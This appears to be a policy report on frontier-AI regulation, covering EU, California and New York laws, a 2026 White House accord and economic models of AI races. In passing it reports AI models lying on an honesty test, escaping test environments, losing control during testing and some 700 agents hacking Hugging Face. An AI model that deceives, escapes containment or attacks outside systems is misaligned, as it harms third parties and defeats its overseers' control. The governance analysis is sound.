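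In August 2025 xAI set an unusually precise limit, saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time and said the limit did not apply to coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 percent of the time, which was within the limit.

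## What happens when law adopts the companies' frameworks?

A company that writes its own limit can also decide when the limit applies, as xAI did when it exempted a coding model from its honesty test. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that make this harder. Companies still write their own frameworks under all three laws, but a public authority can punish some of what they do with those frameworks.

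### The European code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks. They must also test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

These duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to fill in the details. A company that signs the safety chapter must write a framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework must cover four dangers: hacking; harmful manipulation; loss of control; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company sets tiers of risk for each danger and decides which tiers are acceptable. It may continue to develop or sell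 a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must explain that judgment to the AI Office in a report.

The Code therefore sets a condition for stopping, which most company frameworks left vague. The company still chooses how much risk to accept, but the Commission can disagree. It can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and require the company to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the European market. Its listed powers do not include halting a training run. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

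Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the Code went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. The Commission could not fine these developers until August 2, 2026, and it does not seem to have fined any of them by early December.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls it the first American law to regulate frontier developers. The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

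These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and decide whether to release a model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but no official approves the framework, and the law gives no official the power to block a release.

A company can also rewrite its framework whenever it likes, provided it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore holds a company to a commitment only until the company withdraws it. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and nothing in the law prevented this. The requirement to justify changes might still make it harder for companies to weaken their frameworks unnoticed.

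New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows how one state's law can limit another's. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, shorter than California's usual 15 days, and created an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

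Hochul presented the agreement as a common standard with California. This resembles what critics of permissive rules predict, since California's mild law gave her a respectable alternative to a strict one. But Hochul might have weakened or vetoed the bill anyway. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a similar prohibition in 2024, when no state had a milder law to copy.

| Rule | Who writes the framework | Who judges compliance | Highest penalty | Can an authority stop training or release? | Record by early December 2026 |
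|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The company, following the Code if it signed | The Commission's AI Office | 3 percent of revenue or €15 million | Release in the EU, yes; no stated power over training | Fines possible since August; none known |
| California's SB 53 | The company | The attorney general, then a court | $1 million per violation | No | Accusations against OpenAI; no known fine |
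| New York's RAISE Act | The company | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | No | Not yet in force |
| White House accord | The company | Its own board and an auditor it hires | None | No | Signed in September |

The EU could fine a company with $30 billion in yearly revenue up to $900 million (3% of revenue), which is 900 times California's maximum fine for a single violation. California would have to prove hundreds of violations before its penalties could affect such a company's decision to release a profitable model.

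### The first accusations

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. In it, the company promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of the four dangers in the European Code. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for either.

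The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had evaluated both models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But that framework has no category for loss of control, even though OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment in July.

OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, which would satisfy a promise to assign them. But SB 53 also requires a large developer to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new frontier model, so the accusation seems serious. The accusation also suggests that a company may write one framework for the law and use another to make decisions. Anthropic also has a California compliance document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

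Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disputed the group's earlier claim that the February release of GPT-5.3-Codex had broken the law. Before 2026 these would have been complaints about a broken promise, but SB 53 made them allegations of lawbreaking, which only the attorney general can take to court.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, apparently under older laws. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The suit concerns the two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face involving about 700 AI agents. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed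 only 27 publicly. OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab," according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

SB 53's narrow definitions may explain why the state relied on older law. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A hack that injured nobody could easily fall outside these definitions.

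The older laws also let a court order a company to stop a practice, while SB 53 provides only fines for breaking a framework. The state is asking for such orders against OpenAI, along with $2,500 for each violation by each defendant and any profits from the violations. If the suit succeeds, a law that doesn't mention AI could constrain OpenAI more than SB 53 does.

### When compliance becomes a shield

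Obeying a safety rule can protect a company in court to different degrees. American courts generally treat compliance as evidence that a company took reasonable care, but a jury can still find the company negligent. Under a stronger form of protection, courts presume that a company meeting a certain standard has met its legal duties. The strongest protection is immunity, which ends the case however careless the company was.

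The AI Act grants a presumption of conformity to companies that follow a harmonized standard, a technical standard that the EU's official standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Code of Practice gives less protection. Companies may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists, but the Code states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance." The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, which favors signatories, but it can still find them in breach. Even a full presumption would cover only duties under the Act and would not bar an injured person from suing under other laws.

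SB 53 has no general shield of this kind. Its main exception is that the state may let a developer follow an equally strict federal rule for reporting incidents instead. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI had asked for a broader exception, which would have treated a company as compliant with state rules if it had signed the European Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Signing the Code would then have been enough in California, even though the Code doesn't count as proof of compliance in Europe.

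Senator Cynthia Lummis went further in June 2025 with the RISE Act, a bill that would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over errors made while professionals such as doctors were using their products. In return, developers would publish technical descriptions of their models. The bill is the clearest example of a proposal to license AI through disclosure, because a company could gain immunity by describing a product that no official had found to be safe.

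American law on medical products shows why it matters what officials check before they grant protection from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred a patient's claims over a burst catheter because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device before sale and a federal statute blocked state requirements that differed from the FDA's. Such reviews took about 1,200 hours on average. But in 1996 the court allowed suits over devices that the FDA had cleared only for being similar to older ones, and in 2009 it allowed a suit over an approved drug. Approval therefore does not always prevent lawsuits, but the court gave it most weight where the FDA had examined the product's safety and Congress had limited state law.

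### Federal limits on state law

Congress could override the state laws with federal law, which is called preemption. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. When supporters tried to add preemption to a defense bill that November, 36 state attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The president cannot repeal state laws, so SB 53 stayed in force.

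Two 2026 proposals to override state AI laws show how much depends on what Congress offers in exchange. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also have overridden state laws, but included a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models.

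Preemption licenses development if it removes state rules and puts little in their place. The Senate draft could have constrained companies more than SB 53 does, because it would have let the federal government block a model, which California has no power to do. Its value would have depended on how willing the government was to use that power. In September, consumer and safety groups asked senators to set a federal minimum that states could exceed. They also wanted government, not companies, to set the standards, and they wanted mandatory independent audits.

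The Senate passed neither version. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks between the parties had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether negotiators would introduce a bill before the November election. Two days later, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican had blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner.

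Trump had meanwhile signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, under which developers can let federal officials examine advanced models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* stresses that this review is voluntary. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, which the final order cut to about a month.

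### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after a summer in which several companies' models had hacked outside systems. The executives represented OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and is about a page long.

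According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the signatories agreed to four layers of control. First, each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that the models do not hack systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor should do the same. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

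Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) misleadingly says that the accord "mandates" these controls. Trump called it "morally binding," but it created no legal requirements, penalties or regulator. It also doesn't specify any result that would require a company to stop. It promises more on outside auditing than SB 53, which only requires companies to explain how they use outside assessors. But the company chooses the auditors, and they report to its board.

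The accord might still have some indirect legal force. In its suit, California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices, and a company that signed the accord and ignored it could face a similar claim. Such a case would be easier to win if the company had no auditor than if someone thought its controls were too weak.

Officials immediately used the accord to defend the industry. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing," and that his adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start." Its text includes a statement that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

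This is good evidence that the accord helped make self-regulation look respectable, at least in the White House's own account, but much weaker evidence that it prevented a stricter law. The Senate talks had stalled before anyone signed the accord, and Trump already opposed new safety rules. To show that the accord blocked legislation, critics would need to find a senator who cited it as a reason for opposing a bill.

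### Do the laws protect the largest companies?

Sacks argued in 2025 that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture, meaning rules that would serve its own interests. The general worry is reasonable, because large companies can afford lawyers, evaluators and security staff more easily than new rivals can, and they often help write the standards.

SB 53 gives this worry limited support, because frontier developers with less than $500 million in yearly revenue don't have to publish a framework and have only lighter duties, such as reporting critical incidents. The European Code lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways. Writing a framework also costs little compared with training a frontier model, so the requirement probably keeps few competitors out.

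Capture alone doesn't explain OpenAI's behavior either. OpenAI opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it after its models hacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that expected the law to protect it from competition should have supported it from the beginning. By August 2026, OpenAI had already paid to comply, so stricter rules might have cost it less than they would cost newer rivals, but it also badly needed to look responsible.

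Supporters of the disclosure laws, including Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 in 2025, see them as a way to stop companies from abandoning safety practices under competitive pressure. Such a law also binds a company's rivals, which its own promise cannot do. But if each company chooses its own rules, the law requires a careless company to follow only the lax framework it wrote. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini, "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

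### Disclosure and permission

Under a true licensing regime, a company needs an authority's permission before it acts, and the authority can refuse. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to a Senate subcommittee that an agency license the most capable AI systems, with the power to revoke licenses. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a framework for legislation that September, but Congress didn't adopt it.

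SB 53 and a licensing system would differ in practice when the evidence is unclear, as it was in Anthropic's tests for biological weapons risks. Under SB 53, a company can describe an ambiguous result, explain its safeguards and release the model. A licensing agency could refuse permission until the company produced better evidence, as the FDA can with a new drug. If good evidence takes longer to gather than the next model takes to build, licensing could slow development considerably.

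A license for release, however, would not cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during testing, before the company sold them to anyone. To prevent such incidents, an agency would have to license training or internal use. It would then need to know what was happening inside the companies' data centers and employ people who could judge it, even though the companies could pay those people more than the agency could.

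Licensing can constrain an industry and protect it at the same time, as it has with nuclear power in the United States. Each reactor needs a federal license, and regulators authorized no new ones to be built between 1978 and 2012, though high costs and slow growth in electricity demand were also responsible. The law also protects the industry. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has limited how much reactor operators must pay after an accident, and states cannot set their own rules on radiation safety. Licensed operators can also say that a federal agency has examined their reactors, which is a stronger public defense than citing a document they wrote themselves.

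AI licensing could follow the same pattern. It would give regulators the power to refuse, which the American disclosure laws lack, but it would probably favor incumbents more than those laws do, since a new company could not sell anything while it waited for a decision. Lawmakers could reduce the legitimizing effect by granting licenses without limiting liability or overriding stricter state rules. Companies would resist, because legal protection is one of the main things a government can offer them in exchange for accepting a license.

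## Do safety rules slow a race in models and experiments?

An agency that licensed training runs could slow a race by refusing permission. Most existing rules instead require safeguards. These make development less dangerous at any given speed, but a developer that feels safer may go faster, which researchers call risk compensation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of seatbelts, which can lead drivers to take more risks. Whether a safeguard reduces total risk therefore depends on how much faster developers go once they have it.

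### An illustration

In a hypothetical example, total risk equals the hazard per unit of speed multiplied by speed. Speed rises as hazard falls, in proportion to hazard^(−e), so total risk is proportional to hazard^(1 − e).

Suppose a rule halves the hazard. If e is 0.5, developers go 1.41 times as fast, and total risk falls to about 71 percent of its former level (0.5 × 1.41). If e is 1.5, they go 2.83 times as fast, and total risk rises to about 141 percent of its former level. If e is 1, they go twice as fast and total risk stays the same, so the rule lowers total risk only when e is below 1.

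A high e is likely when fear of an accident is the main thing holding developers back, when the first to finish wins a large prize, and when each developer speeds up because its rivals do. A low e is likely when a shortage of chips, electricity or staff already limits speed, or when the safeguards use time and computing power. Indifference to danger also lowers e, because a company that never slowed down out of caution has no reason to speed up when the danger falls. A required safeguard is therefore least likely to backfire with the most reckless developers.

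### The first race models

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) traces a growing literature to *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the 2016 paper's model. Each team has a capability, which is how quickly it could build transformative AI without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down but make a disaster less likely if it wins. Every team can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety, which pushes its rivals to do the same.

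In this model, a rule that forced the same safety level on every team would work well, because each team would lose the same amount of speed and none would lose its place. But the model assumes that the chance of disaster depends only on how careful the winner is, and not separately on how fast the teams go, so it leaves out risk compensation.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when regulation is worth having. In their model, developers race in pairs and gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at normal speed. Unsafe ones move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings.

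When a large prize is close, whether regulation helps depends on p, the chance that an unsafe winner loses its prize to a setback. Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If everyone is unsafe, prizes arrive 1.5 times as quickly, but each winner keeps its prize only with probability 1 − p. Developers as a group then do better by being unsafe only if 1.5 × (1 − p) is greater than 1, which means p is below about 33 percent. But an unsafe developer also takes prizes from safe rivals, so unsafe strategies spread whenever p is below about 78 percent. Regulation helps between 33 and 78 percent, where developers would all be better off safe but competition pushes them to be unsafe. Above 78 percent, developers are safe even without regulation, and below 33 percent, regulation stifles useful work.

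The lower threshold is far too permissive for a catastrophe. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average earnings, so a 30 percent chance of disaster can count as acceptable. They report that the results hold when a setback also hurts the other competitors, but their measure still leaves out people outside the race. If a disaster could kill those people, regulation would be worth having at a much lower p.

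*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reports later work by the same group, in which punishing all unsafe development also suppressed beneficial risk-taking where the danger was low. Punishing unsafe development only when developers had made a voluntary commitment avoided most of this problem. California's SB 53 similarly penalizes a company for breaking its own framework.

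### When a safer technology makes a race riskier

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies risk compensation with a model of two states that each want to be first to use a powerful technology. In each period a state can wait and learn more, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the strongest version it can build. The strongest version is the most likely to win and the most likely to cause a disaster, which both states consider worse than losing.

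In one of their examples, the two states are only mildly hostile. If each use of the strongest version carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster, both states always use it. Above 17 percent, the state that is behind waits, and above 20 percent the leader waits too. A safety improvement that cut the chance from 21 to 16 percent would make each use about a quarter safer, but both states would stop waiting, and the overall chance of disaster would rise. Further improvements would bring it down again, since the states would already be using the strongest version. In terms of the illustration, e is far above 1 at the two thresholds and zero between them.

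Greater hostility makes disaster more likely overall, but safety improvements start to reduce that risk sooner because bitter rivals were not holding back in the first place. Stafford and colleagues chose the percentages to show how the model behaves, not to describe any actual weapon. The example shows that a safety gain can make disaster more likely, but not how often this happens.

Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing a safety-conscious developer reliably promotes safety only if that developer is much more safety-conscious than its rivals.

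### Can rivals slow down without a rule?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a technology. Each can change speed at any time and see what the other has done. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, more slowly than the firms' top speed. A disaster becomes possible only once either firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge. It could then end both firms' profits at any moment, and the danger may grow with the gap. The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge.

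An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone. When the hazard is low, pacing is not an equilibrium for two firms that start level with safety knowledge, because either would gain by racing. When the hazard is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the hazard is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not.

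The two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed, α is how quickly a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how quickly that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. In several of the paper's examples, α is 2 and β is 1. If safety advances at half of top speed, the cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, so at a constant hazard of 0.7 the firms could end up either racing or pacing. If a safeguard cut the hazard to 0.4, the firms could no longer sustain pacing. They would race, when without the safeguard they might have kept the danger at zero, and if they raced forever, disaster would eventually be certain.

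Faster safety research has the opposite effect and encourages restraint. If g rose to 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same hazard of 0.4 would be high enough to rule out constant racing. When safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can, a firm gives up little by waiting for it. Company safeguards such as filters on dangerous requests seem mainly to make it less dangerous to run ahead of safety knowledge, and so to encourage racing, though what engineers learn from building them may also speed up safety research.

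Both firms in the model know exactly where the safe limit lies, unlike real companies. Anthropic's tests for biological weapons risks, for example, came back ambiguous. On the other hand, the model's firms care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can develop a model internally before its rival finds out, it can build a lead that the rival's response won't erase. At intermediate hazards, pacing survives only if the rival finds out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for outside evaluators who work inside a company and report its progress.

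In other models, openness can reduce safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states which learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they discover they are far apart, but may cut safety drastically to win if they discover they are nearly level. The two papers are compatible because information helps when a firm can use it to catch a rival breaking a mutual slowdown, but can do harm when it reveals only that the race is close.

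Rivals might also share technology in exchange for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain much like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When leadership is very valuable, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small.

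### Three labs, one catastrophe

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) makes the most detailed attempt to quantify a race between AI companies. Gan models three labs going through a "takeoff," which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, each lab devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The baseline takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

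A month of delay gives safety research more time, but it also means another month with a dangerous model in use. In the baseline, the benefit of more research time is larger, so delay lowers the risk. A single lab still has reason to hurry because it wants its profits sooner, counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize if it arrives early.

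Gan expresses these reasons as a hurdle, the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. For scale, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. The hurdle for a racing lab is about 0.083, made up of 0.0025 for impatience, 0.005 for the hazard it ignores and 0.075 for the contest. Under a common rule that set one pace for all three labs, the hurdle would be just 0.0025, because no lab loses its place when all of them slow down equally.

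| Scenario | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race with 25% for safety research | 75% | About 16 months | 53.6% |
| One lab adopts the common rule's pace alone | Its rivals use 35% | About 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
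| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The second row is a pure safety rule, which requires every lab to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety research but lets it choose its own speed. The labs learn about safety roughly 1.6 times as fast. Each extra month of delay then removes less danger, so the labs have less reason to wait. They shift as much computing power as they can to capability research, taking all of what had served customers. The takeoff gets about two months shorter, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. If a common rule also set the pace, the same safety share would lower the chance to 4.1 percent.

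In Gan's model, the safety rule clearly helps, even though the labs race faster under it. Gan measures this risk compensation for a related change that makes safety research more productive, and finds that the faster race offsets 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

The comparison with 4.1 percent also makes the common rule look too favorable, because the large advantage of limiting speed comes from limiting it severely. Without the extra safety spending, that rule keeps capability research at 0.06 percent of computing power and stretches the takeoff to nearly six years, which is close to a halt. A common rule that could delay the takeoff by at most a year would leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe, not far below the chance under the safety rule alone.

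### Pledges that bind only some labs

A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. If one lab adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This drop is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. With milder restraint, the share is only slightly higher. A lab that cuts its own research to 10 percent achieves 30 percent of the reduction from a common rule at that level.

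When one lab restrains itself slightly, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what each lab is worth without it, and speed up if the prize is comparatively small. The baseline prize is exactly at the threshold between these cases, so a small first step by one lab doesn't change its rivals' behavior.

In Gan's model, a pledge by all three labs to keep a common pace would not hold either, since each would gain by breaking it. Gan concludes that the White House accord, which covers safety controls but not speed, will not slow the race. That conclusion is stronger than the model can support, because each lab picks one research share for the whole takeoff and never reacts to the others, so no lab can punish a rival for breaking a promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms do react, and the threat of a race can keep both to a slow pace without outside enforcement, so voluntary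 pledges on speed can sometimes work. Real companies can respond to each other, often late and with poor information, but the accord contains no pledge on speed for them to enforce.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common rule's pace if every lab published its capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead by hurrying. But this requires labs to publish everything. In practice, companies would keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read the rest.

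### How much depends on the calibration

The 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also modeled Anthropic's training delay. Gan bases how much safety research helps on another judgment from that example, that strict regulation would lower the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent.

The 50 percent that racing labs spend on capability research is also an assumption. Gan chose it, then set how decisive the commercial contest is so that the model would reproduce it. The model therefore shows how decisive the contest must be if labs race this hard, but not whether they do. If the contest is half as decisive, capability research falls to 8 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. If it is twice as decisive, labs put all they can into capability research and the chance of catastrophe rises to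 81 percent.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule still lowers it, to 3.8 percent, but the gain is 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest between labs then explains 44 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, down from about 65 percent, and the hazard that labs ignore matters more. (Both figures average over the order in which one removes the two causes.) If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest makes the labs choose the assumed pace.

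Delay also helps only if labs learn about safety in the meantime. Otherwise, slowing down would just keep them exposed to danger for longer, and even a common rule would not require it. In the model, labs lose nothing when they move computing power from customers to research. A real company would lose revenue, so it would probably not respond to a safety rule by moving all of that capacity. The model may therefore exaggerate risk compensation.

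### People racing in pairs

Few experiments have tested how people behave in a technology race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Participants competed in pairs, each playing a company. In every round they chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The winner earned a bonus worth £2.

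Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback, which could make a winner lose everything earned in the race. A participant who always chose unsafe development faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, although the researchers had predicted before collecting data that they would be. The researchers also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict their decisions, but it did not.

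The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after these predictions failed. People who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often than people who were ahead. Their odds of choosing it also roughly doubled if their opponent had just chosen it.

The evidence on the effect of falling behind is fragile. The effect is barely statistically significant in one of the two full models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Both estimates are for rounds after both players had chosen safe development. In simpler versions of the analysis, people who were ahead instead chose unsafe development slightly more often. The opponent's last choice is a more consistent predictor, but it narrowly misses significance in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance. A new experiment designed to test these two patterns could settle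 whether they are real.

The experiment also gives a rough measure of risk compensation, though the researchers do not present it that way. People chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 percent. A winner who behaved like the average participant would have faced about a 6 percent risk of a setback at the lower maximum (0.10 × 0.64) and about a one-third risk at the higher one (0.60 × 0.56). Cutting the maximum risk to a sixth therefore cut the winner's risk to about a fifth. If we use the share of unsafe choices as a measure of speed, e is only about 0.08.

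That comparison is imperfect because the researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how the others behaved, and because it had a much larger share of South African participants. The setback also fell only on the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm people outside the race. And people playing for a few pounds may react to danger differently from a company's board, which has investors, lawyers and months to think.

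### Why the size of the effect is unknown

The models give good reason to expect some risk compensation when a rule improves safety and leaves developers free to choose their speed. They differ on whether it could outweigh the improvement. It does not in Gan's calibration, but it can in the models of Stafford and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, where a small drop in danger can lead cautious rivals to start racing. The critics' claim that safety rules could make a race more dangerous is therefore coherent, but it applies to rivals who were holding back because of the danger. A rule that limits everyone's speed does not have this problem if developers cannot evade it.

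Neither the models nor the experiment gives a value of e for real AI companies. The models take the danger, the prize and the value of safety research as inputs, and nobody has measured any of them. Changing those inputs within a reasonable range can move the modeled chance of catastrophe by tens of percentage points. The experiment measures behavior, but in a game whose designers set the danger.

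Researchers could study how a safety rule affects speed by recording how much computing power companies put into capability research before and after the rule takes effect, and comparing companies that it covers with similar ones that it doesn't. To calculate e, they would also have to know how far the rule had lowered the chance of a catastrophe, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate that.

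## Could advanced AI be banned as some weapons were?

Nobody can yet calculate how much a safety rule speeds up an AI race. A ban on the most dangerous systems would make that calculation unnecessary, if states could agree on one and enforce it. Governments already face a similar choice between regulating and banning autonomous weapons.

### Forbidding some autonomous weapons and regulating others

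Many supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want it to ban some of them and regulate the rest. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with any that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Human Rights Watch supports a similar ban and would regulate other autonomous weapons. Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed allowing the remaining weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, limiting how long and over what area the weapons operate, and requiring that a person be able to switch them off. Under such a treaty, a ship could keep a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, but an army could not send out autonomous drones to hunt for soldiers.

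The ICRC (2026) gives two reasons for singling out weapons that target people. The weapons might attack wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the laws of war protect, and police forces might adopt them. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) contrasts the majority of states, which want regulation, with civil society groups that want a preemptive ban. The two positions are closer than they sound, since the ban Human Rights Watch wants would leave many autonomous weapons legal.

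The main argument for settling for regulation is that the powers building these weapons might accept it. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. All five stayed out of the landmine ban but accepted the convention's weaker rules on mines. In a working paper that Edwards quotes, the United States also argues that governments could adopt and update nonbinding rules faster, and that such rules would not create a separate legal regime for countries that ratify a treaty. It has long worried that a treaty would hold back only the countries that obey it, and Breaking Defense (2023) described its fear that a treaty would hobble even life-saving uses of the technology there.

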